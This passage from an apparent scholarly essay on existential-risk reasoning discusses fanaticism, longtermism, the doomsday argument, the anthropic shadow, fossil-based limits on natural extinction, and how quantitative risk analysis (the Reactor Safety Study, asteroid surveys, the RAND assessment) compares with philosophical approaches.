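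One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This deals with the mugger, but it is hard to apply to large shared projects. If a million donors together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each reduces it by 10⁻⁸ on average. If they all ignored contributions that small, a worthwhile project would not happen. A rule for ignoring improbable outcomes, rather than small changes in probability, also wouldn't necessarily apply to a 20% risk of extinction, even if one person can change that risk only slightly.

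Another reply is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. If no outcome can count more than a million times as much as saving one life, a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of the best possible outcome is worth almost nothing. Many economists prefer this approach, in which people maximise the expectation of a bounded "utility" instead of value itself. The drawback is that extra lives count for less and less as the total approaches the ceiling.

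Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism leads to worse problems than accepting it. His simplest argument starts with a guaranteed benefit and trades it for a much larger payoff that is very slightly less certain, which seems like an improvement. We can then repeat this sort of trade. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.999 and the payoff by ten, the probability falls below one in ten billion after about 23,000 steps. Someone who accepts every trade, and agrees that a series of improvements must end in something better, has accepted a fanatical gamble. To stop, they have to refuse a trade that greatly increases the payoff for a very small loss of certainty.

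He also adapts an objection Parfit made to a different theory. If there is a ceiling on total value, how much an extra life counts depends on how much value the world already contains. A donor choosing between charities might then need to know how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how happy they were, although neither charity can affect them. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

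He doesn't think we should reject fanaticism just because it feels absurd, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰, but a weaker reason to trust the calculation, because the people who supply its probabilities have the same limitations.

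Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the middle position that rational people may give more or less weight to such long shots, though he rules out the most extreme forms of both fanaticism and its rejection. On that view, people may use expected value to weigh Bostrom's smallest probabilities, but they don't have to follow it fully.

The case for reducing existential risk doesn't always depend on fanaticism. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million could still support a government programme that lowered the risk from 20% to 19%. But the case for Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ rests almost entirely on being willing to multiply a minute change in probability by an astronomical value.

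### Greaves and MacAskill

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, gave the most systematic version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (2019). They argued that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and has most of its benefits there. This claim is broader than maxipok, since someone might improve the far future without changing the risk of extinction.

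Greaves and MacAskill argue from the size of the future and answer objections about facts, values and how to make decisions under uncertainty. They estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost about 14 cents per life saved in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. The asteroid example is useful because astronomers can estimate how often impacts occur. But the 14-cent figure counts future lives, so it still depends on what other dangers those people would face.

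An action can be best without being a duty. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue that we are morally required to help the far future because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Many people who reject utilitarianism would accept a duty to help others a great deal when it requires little sacrifice. They could also set limits, for instance by forbidding anyone to violate people's rights to reduce existential risk. But the argument still depends on the benefits being large, so it doesn't avoid Thorstad's objection.

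### Other routes to the same priority

Some reasons for preventing extinction don't depend on counting future lives. Extinction would leave people's projects unfinished and end every nation, culture and family. Ord adds that we might owe it to past generations to preserve what they handed down, and that humanity could be the only intelligent life in the universe. These reasons don't measure how much better a trillion descendants would be than a billion, so they don't produce astronomical numbers.

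The interests of people now alive are another reason. Bostrom considered a version of utilitarianism on which we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. In 2003, extinction would have cut perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He thought this loss, though vast, was roughly comparable to the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that on this view reducing existential risk would be a "very important but not completely dominating concern".

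He added that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%, and the benefit to them might be so great that reducing existential risk would again come first. But those people could also die of old age before the technology arrived, so someone who cared only about them would have to balance safety against speed and could no longer argue that safety is worth millions of years of delay.

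Without that possibility, the stakes are large but finite. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, that would justify spending about $40 million. An action that achieved the same reduction for less could compete with malaria nets even counting only people alive today. Whether any such action exists depends on how large the risk is and how much a given sum would reduce it.

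## Reasoning from our own survival

Researchers would normally estimate a risk by counting past cases, but humanity has never gone extinct. Some early authors started instead from the undisputed fact that we exist now. Carter and Leslie used our place in the order of human births to predict how many people will ever live. Later researchers used how long humanity has already survived to set an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes.

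### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it, and Leslie published the first clear account in 1989. *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), illustrates the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards in each urn. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random and get number 7. The chance of drawing that number was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. You should therefore be about 99.999% confident that you chose the small urn.

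Carter and Leslie treat your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births, like the number on the ball. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. After studying the known dangers, you give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. Estimates of the number of births so far include 60 billion and 100 billion, so let your rank be 100 billion. If you could equally well have been any human who ever lives, your chance of having that exact rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance:

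0.05 ÷ 200 billion : 0.95 ÷ 200 trillion = 50 : 0.95

The smaller total now has a probability of 50 ÷ 50.95, or about 98%.

Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts the probabilities people start with. Someone who began with a one-in-a-million probability for the smaller total would end with about one in a thousand. Leslie also thought people could still improve their prospects, and hoped the argument would make them more careful.

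If the argument is sound, it also undercuts Bostrom's astronomical numbers. A future with a thousand times as many people as another becomes a thousand times less probable relative to the smaller one, so its size no longer makes it dominate the calculation.

In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version that uses time. If the moment at which you observe something isn't special, he argued, you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifespan. There is then a 95% chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott had first seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By his rule, it had an even chance of lasting between about 3 and 24 more years, and it fell after 20.

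Bostrom objects that Gott ignores everything we know about a thing except its age. For example, someone who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't use its age to predict how long it will last. Leslie's version avoids this mistake because it includes such knowledge in the starting probabilities.

### Are we a random sample?

The doomsday argument assumes that you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom calls the general version of this assumption, which covers all observers, the self-sampling assumption. One objection is that nobody picked us from a list of past and future people, whereas somebody does draw a ball in the urn example. Leslie defended the assumption by arguing that people should consider their position fairly typical unless they have evidence to the contrary.

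One reply adds a second assumption, the self-indication assumption, which exactly cancels the shift. According to this assumption, your existence is evidence that there are many observers, because you are more likely to exist if more people do. In the example, the larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so the odds go from 5 : 95 to 5 : 95,000. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which brings the odds back to 5 : 95.

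Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, credits this reply to Dennis Dieks and defends it with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads she puts ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails she puts a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are in one of the first ten rooms. If she picked her subjects at random from a large pool, you were 100 times more likely to take part on tails than on heads, which offsets the evidence from your room number and leaves the probability of heads at 50%. If she had guaranteed you a place whatever the result, the probability of heads would be 99%. Olum thinks real life is like the random selection, since nobody had to exist.

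But the self-indication assumption has a consequence that is hardly easier to accept than the doomsday argument. Bostrom imagines two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. Under the assumption, a philosopher could be almost certain that the theory with more observers was true before physicists had done the experiment to decide between the two.

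Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails, though he rejects many of the usual objections. The most serious difficulty is the choice of reference class, the group from which you are supposedly a random sample. Olum changes his example so that heads produces ten humans and tails produces the same ten plus 990 chimpanzees. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, the coin almost certainly landed heads. If they don't, the probability of heads is 50%. It is hard to see why chimpanzees' intelligence should affect the answer when you already know you are human. The forum post *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* quotes Bostrom as saying that this problem is "still unsolved, and it is a serious one for the doomsayer".

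The choice of reference class also affects what "doom" means. If our distant descendants are too different from us to count, there could be few humans in total and still a long and flourishing future.

Another objection is that the doomsday argument conflicts with ordinary chances. Olum imagines a gambler who will fund space colonies if she wins at dice. The doomsday argument implies that she should expect to lose, because winning would make her one of the very earliest people. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, answers the argument with a version of the principle that people should usually match their confidence to the chances they know. On this view, a gambler who knows that her dice are fair should base her confidence of winning on the odds of the dice.

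Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines a version of the doomsday argument that uses importance instead of birth rank. On this version, we are unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live, so if our era seems decisive for humanity, we should be more confident that humanity won't outlast it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a few dangerous centuries will determine an immense future. Mogensen thinks his version avoids the crucial flaw of the original, but he also thinks there are ways to resist its conclusion.

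### The anthropic shadow

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some histories leave anyone alive to observe them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this effect makes the record of past catastrophes look too mild. The "anthropic shadow" covers events so severe, or so severe and recent, that we couldn't be here if they had happened.

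Ćirković and colleagues' main example is an eruption like that of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also still be living on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. The discrepancy grows as eruptions become deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records deserve no confidence when an event would certainly have killed everyone.

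Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid and comet impacts, super-eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, wherever those estimates rely mainly on traces found on Earth. Astronomers can reduce it by looking for asteroids directly or counting exploding stars in other galaxies, since this evidence doesn't depend on Earth having escaped disaster. Ćirković and colleagues also used the bias to criticise the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders.

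As a possible illustration, they plotted known impact craters by size and age and pointed to the lack of very large recent ones. But very large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would probably contain none even without a selection effect.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the factor of 5.5 but thinks it is the answer to the wrong question. The factor relates a known chance of eruption to the frequency survivors would probably find in their records, whereas geologists know the frequency and want to estimate the chance.

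To see the difference, suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived, and that the chance of surviving an eruption is again 10%. We can then compare an eruption chance of 1 in 2 per period with one of 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, the record has one eruption | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
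| Both together | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. The first row shows the evidence that Thomas says they neglect, which is that people would probably not have lasted so long if eruptions were frequent. With a long enough record, the two together give an estimate close to the observed frequency, as if there were no shadow.

Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can study Earth's record without any selection effect, and should take the long absence of fatal eruptions as evidence that they are rare. Jack has the same information about Earth, and the only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas doesn't see how that could be evidence about how often eruptions happen.

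The usual analogy is a fishing net with six-inch holes. Catching only large fish with it is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas thinks our long survival is similarly informative, even though we couldn't have observed our own extinction.

This is a strong case against multiplying historical frequencies by 5.5, but it depends on a view about when people should match their confidence to known chances, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the original argument needs a very large number of planets with observers and a very specific reference class. The post treats the first assumption as tolerable but the second as much harder to justify, which is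 the same difficulty the doomsday argument has.

### A limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of humanity's survival to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate of μ a year. The chance of surviving for t years is then

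e^(−μt)

Fossils from Ethiopia show that our species has existed for about 200,000 years. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, the expected number of extinction events over that period, μt, is about 14.3, so the chance of surviving is e^(−14.3), or about one in 1.6 million. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance is about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Dating humanity's origin earlier lowers these limits.

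| Length of the record | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, from the Ethiopian fossils | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years, from a Moroccan fossil | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years, for the whole genus *Homo* | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, and the most cautious, 1 in 14,000 a year, is fairly high, at about 1 in 140 a century. The bound of 1 in 870,000 a year is about 1 in 8,700 a century, close to Ord's estimate for natural risk. The one-in-a-million figure is the probability of surviving this long if the risk is 1 in 14,000 a year, not the probability that the risk is higher than that. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high risk could still believe in one.

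Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether an observation selection effect could undermine the result. Such an effect could arise if early humans needed a long time to develop science, because anyone able to ask the question would then find a long history behind them. But the bias is small if that development depended partly on chance. If humans typically died out within 1,000 years but needed a million years on average to become scientific observers, the few who succeeded would have done so unusually early and would find a history of only about 1,000 years. In the simplest model of this kind, even extremely slow development changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

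The bias becomes severe only if early development was almost impossible. They think this is implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas goes further and says that no correction is needed, since a long preparation would itself be a period that humanity survived, so the limit holds on either argument.

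Other evidence supports the limit of 1 in 87,000 on the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for mammals are also below the limits for our species. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years. Super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years by one estimate. If each one killed everybody, that rate would be hard to reconcile with the limit, but archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the Toba super-eruption. Ćirković and colleagues had cited a suggestion, still controversial, that Toba left only about 1,000 humans alive.

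The main objection is that modern people may not be vulnerable in the same ways as their ancestors. We are more numerous and widespread, which makes extinction less likely, but we also travel quickly and own nuclear weapons. A disease that once killed an isolated group could now spread worldwide, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for an attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this and apply their limits only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. The limits still help with risks that have grown, because anyone who claims that natural diseases now have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern conditions have made them at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times under the strictest limit.

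Our survival record is also evidence only about the risk of extinction. An eruption might permanently end industrial civilisation but leave small groups of foragers alive, and most definitions of existential risk would include this collapse. Humans have survived for two hundred thousand years, but nearly all of that was before farming, so the record can't show how well a world that depends on trade and electricity would recover from such an eruption.

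Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but their fossil evidence covers only the natural risks. For human-made risks, they use President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. If one such war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. They admit that their estimate of human-made risk is much more speculative.

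Both the doomsday argument and the survival limit start from our existence and need a premise that people can dispute. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a roughly constant risk and apply it to a record of human survival that new evidence can change. The Moroccan fossil lengthened that record by more than half and lowered the limit accordingly. If closely related species had usually died out within 20,000 years, we would have reason to doubt the limit altogether. In the doomsday argument, by contrast, the factor of 1,000 comes from dividing one imagined total by the other. Changing the birth rank from 60 billion to 100 billion leaves the answer at 98%, and no fossil can help establish whether we are a random sample from a group that includes people not yet born.

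## Quantitative risk analysis as a rival starting point

Decades before Bostrom defined existential risk, engineers were using quantitative risk analysis to estimate the chances of accidents that had never happened. They listed accident scenarios, estimated how likely each was and how much harm it would do, and stated the uncertainty. The method developed largely in the nuclear industry, where officials wanted to know how likely a meltdown was before one happened, and astronomers later made similar estimates for asteroids. If existential-risk studies had begun with this method, it would have started from scenarios and failure rates rather than a definition of humanity's potential.

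### Three questions

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, engineering consultants who worked on nuclear safety, gave the tradition its standard definition of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). For them, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They list each scenario in a table with its probability and damage, and define risk as the whole table.

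Suppose a factory has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 1,000, and a 1 in a million chance of one that kills 100,000. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 0.1 expected deaths a year for each. Kaplan and Garrick thought such products misleading, because they equate a rare disaster with a common accident. They preferred to define risk as "probability and consequence", and to draw a curve showing the chance of at least 10 deaths, at least 1,000, and so on. They allowed analysts to calculate expected values too, but warned that this loses a great deal of information. Bostrom's arithmetic, by contrast, ends in a single product.

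The engineers and the philosophers largely agree on what probability means. Kaplan and Garrick also use "probability" for a degree of confidence, and keep "frequency" for measured rates. They explain a probability of 0.632 as how confident you should be of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They reject the complaint that probability can't be used without enough data, because they think it is meant for exactly those cases. So both traditions accept putting numbers on unprecedented events.

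Kaplan and Garrick also want analysts to show how unsure they are of each frequency. An analyst might be 90% confident that accidents killing at least 1,000 people happen no more than once in 10,000 years, but only 50% confident that they happen no more than once in 100,000. The result is a family of curves, one for each level of confidence.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts rarely have records of a whole catastrophe, so they build up its probability from smaller failures that they can observe. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. Two emergency pumps stand ready, either of which can keep the core cool, and each fails 1 time in 100. The yearly chance of a meltdown by this route is

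1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A pump might fail because it breaks down or because it loses electricity. If the first happens 9 times in 1,000 and the second once in 1,000, the pump fails about 1 time in 100. Engineers usually combine fault trees with event trees. EDF Energy's *Sub-chapter 15.1*, part of the safety case for a British reactor design, uses fault trees to estimate how often safety systems fail, and gives its results as the frequency of core damage per reactor per year.

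The multiplication above is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that they share a power supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000 and stops both at once. The chance of losing both pumps is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

The yearly chance of a meltdown is now about 1 in 925,000, nearly eleven times higher, although each pump is just as reliable as before. An analyst who overlooks the shared supply will underestimate the risk by that factor, even with perfect data on each pump.

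### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full-scale study of this kind in the early 1970s, directed by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the commission's staff. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the commission as regulator, the study took three years and cost $3 million, and some officials hoped it would prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the safety official Stephen Hanauer's doubt at the outset: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

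The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most meltdowns would kill few people, so the study estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to cause an accident with 1,000 deaths, roughly once in a million years. Seven months before the study came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables. That single fire disabled several emergency systems at once.

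Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) said they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had generally "greatly understated" the uncertainty. They also found that its staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, and that unclear writing made its reasoning hard for reviewers to follow. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had nevertheless commended the methodology.

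The NRC then withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. Research connected with the electricity industry was more favorable. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average accident probability was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's official number, cites an industry finding that the uncertainty was perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

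In March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident revived interest in the study, which had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors of the kind involved. The method, which the nuclear industry calls probabilistic risk assessment, now plays a major role in the NRC's regulation, alongside engineering judgement. The early numbers were unreliable, but the study had divided a possible accident into parts that outsiders could dispute one at a time, whereas nobody can check the value of humanity's whole future in this way.

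### Finding the asteroids

According to Beard and Torres, Lord Byron wondered whether people might one day hurl mountains at an approaching comet. The US Congress did not ask NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids until 1990, ten years after the Alvarez hypothesis that an asteroid impact killed off the dinosaurs. The resulting *Spaceguard Survey* (1992) recommended six telescopes that would find nearly all large asteroids of this kind within 25 years.

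The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison assessed the danger of asteroid and comet impacts in *Nature* in 1994. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that an object about 2 kilometres wide would hit the Earth in the next century, and thought such an impact would kill a large fraction of the world's population. They put an American's lifetime chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, similar to the chance of dying in a plane crash.

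Asteroid impacts have killed hardly anyone in recorded history, but because rare large impacts would kill so many people, each person's risk of dying in one is much higher than the few past deaths would lead us to expect. If an impact once in 500,000 years killed a quarter of humanity, each person's chance of dying in one would be 1 in 2 million a year, or about 1 in 27,000 over a life of 75 years. Chapman and Morrison could therefore compare asteroids with ordinary dangers without counting future generations.

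In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it reached that goal by about 2011. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in one century out of 6,000 on average. By 2020 astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids and established that none of the ones they had found would hit in the next hundred years. Ord therefore counts only the undiscovered 5%, which puts the chance of an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

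The telescopes reduced the risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, in which risk depends on what the observer knows, even though they didn't move any asteroids. Kaplan and Garrick's example is a man in Los Angeles who thought it was safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. A search can also raise the estimate. In February 2025 NASA briefly gave 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations brought the figure close to zero.

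By late 2025 astronomers had catalogued more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids, but they had found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region. They also can't rule out a comet arriving from the outer solar system with little warning. Still, no other large risk in the field has had its estimate revised so clearly by new data. Asteroids are unusually well suited to this kind of revision, because their orbits are predictable and observing them doesn't change their behaviour.

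### Risk analysts turn to global catastrophe

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, used cost-benefit analysis on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. When nobody knew the probability of a disaster, he sometimes worked backwards from what governments spent to the probability that spending implied. If a government will spend no more than $10 million a year to remove the risk of a $100 trillion loss, it is behaving as if the yearly chance of that loss were about 1 in 10 million. If experts think the chance is higher, the government should probably spend more.

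In 2007 Jason Matheny published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in *Risk Analysis*, the journal whose first issue had carried Kaplan and Garrick's paper. He considered a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. If humanity would otherwise survive for 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, the system would save an expected 8 billion years of life, at a cost of $2.50 per year of life.

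The calculation is standard in form for risk analysis, but the low price comes from the philosophers' premise about future generations. If we count only ten billion people with an average of 40 years left, the same system saves 200,000 life-years at $100,000 each. Thorstad's objection that such figures ignore other dangers also applies here.

Garrick extended his method to large disasters in *Quantifying and Controlling Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His case studies included a hurricane striking New Orleans, an asteroid impact and a terrorist attack on an electricity grid. He used the same three questions for every disaster he analysed, though only some could be global.

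Seth Baum and the risk analyst Tony Barrett brought this training into the new field when they founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. Jehn and colleagues list it with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre among the institutes that grew out of the early work. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a fault tree to model how a false alarm could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In 2017 Barrett and Baum drew fault trees for catastrophes caused by a superintelligent machine.

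In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his paper *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum argues that quantifying a risk matters only when the figure could change a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, for example, is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He also says that decision-makers are often less interested in the final number than in what they can learn about the problem from the analysis. This defends the method's weakest results quite well, but it doesn't help a government that has to divide a fixed budget between pandemics and nuclear war.

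### The RAND assessment

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 with bipartisan support, as the political scientist Roger Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* (2024). The act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, which they commissioned from a research centre run by RAND, an American policy institute. The act defines an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction, so it leaves out the permanent tyrannies and stagnation that Bostrom's definition includes.

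In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered the six hazards that the act names. They reviewed unclassified research and asked, for each hazard, how it could cause a catastrophe, what harm it would do, how uncertain the evidence is, whether the risk will change in the next decade and what could reduce it. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings.

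| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km wide hits about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One super-eruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, but little knowledge of when, where and with what global effects | Steady or falling |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
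| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong that natural outbreaks will increase, little on accidents or engineered germs | Rising |
| Artificial intelligence | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, but by an unknown amount |

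Willis and colleagues relied mostly on "storylines", which trace how a disaster could unfold and help planners find points to intervene. They did not make probabilities their main result because the evidence for several of the six hazards is too thin, and they doubt that experts could give trustworthy figures for dangers that are very new or poorly understood. They also think the hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

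In *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguishes analyses that calculate both probabilities and consequences from qualitative ones that describe a risk with adjectives such as "small". By that standard, much of RAND's assessment is qualitative. The hazards with the best-established frequencies are asteroids and supervolcanoes, which human choices influence least and which Ord considers least likely to destroy humanity's future. RAND gives no probability for engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence, the dangers he fears most.

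Kaplan and Garrick would probably have objected that analysts with poor evidence should give a wide range of probabilities rather than none. But a range as wide as "negligible to over 80%" gives a planner little guidance, and RAND's storylines may be more useful. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, and research or adaptable strategies where it isn't.

### How much of a rival it was

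By 2002 quantitative risk analysis was an established discipline with its own journals, regulators and professional societies. *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Garrick 2001) describes a meeting of Kaplan, Lewis and many other specialists in California from 31 May to 2 June 2001, months before Bostrom's paper. The discipline had methods for estimating the chance of events that had never happened and a history of public correction, both of which the philosophers lacked when they began.

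But risk analysts mostly studied hazards one at a time, often because an agency responsible for one hazard was paying them. A nuclear regulator has no reason to ask about asteroids, nor NASA about engineered viruses. Nobody's job was to consider everything that could end humanity. Posner came close to doing so in 2004, but only after Bostrom and Rees had written about these dangers as a group.

Quantitative risk analysis has no built-in reason to put extinction in a separate class. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills 100%, and the two are close together at the far end of a curve of possible death tolls. Both would fall into the top category of RAND's scale for deaths, "billions or more". Elsewhere, Willis and colleagues do distinguish extinction from the collapse of civilisation, and say they have little confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe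 would lead to either. They wanted a framework that people with different ethical views could accept, so they did not adopt the argument that trillions of possible future lives should dominate policy.

An analyst could add the loss of future generations as another kind of damage, since Kaplan and Garrick explicitly allow for several kinds, such as lost lives and lost property. But their method can't determine how much weight, if any, a lost future should get. That judgement has to come from elsewhere, and Parfit's and Bostrom's arguments are relevant to it. The philosophers had little to offer on how often pumps fail or asteroids hit.

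Kaplan and Garrick also differ from Bostrom on when a risk is acceptable. They say no risk is acceptable in isolation, but that a large risk can be worth taking if it brings large enough benefits and no safer option offers the same ones. Bostrom's maxipok is a rule of thumb that gives priority to avoiding existential catastrophe. The two approaches can agree in practice if the future is valuable enough, but Kaplan and Garrick would expect to see the costs and benefits of each option first.

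The two traditions shared so many people that calling them rivals can be misleading. Posner wrote a chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 collection. Matheny used a philosopher's premise in a risk analysis journal, later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and became head of RAND in 2022. In their government assessment, Willis and colleagues thank Matheny for advice, quote his 2007 paper as an example of the utilitarian case, and discuss Bostrom's and Ord's definitions at length. They draw on both traditions without treating them as competitors.

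### Where the method fails

A list of scenarios can never be complete. A critic of the Reactor Safety Study could say that he was worried about the accidents nobody had thought of, not the ones it listed. Kaplan and Garrick reply that analysts can add an "other" category and estimate its probability from the fact that no unlisted accident has happened yet. They also point out that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted dangers too.

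The first reply is only as strong as the safety record behind it. If reactors run for 1,000 years in total without an unlisted accident, we can be fairly confident that such accidents happen less than once in about 330 years, since a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of leaving the record clean. We can't conclude from that record that they happen less than once in a million years. For a new technology that could end civilisation the first time it fails, a few clean years are almost no evidence of safety. The second reply is fair, but unlisted dangers needn't be equally common in every industry. An industry with a century of accidents behind it probably has fewer of them left than one that began last year.

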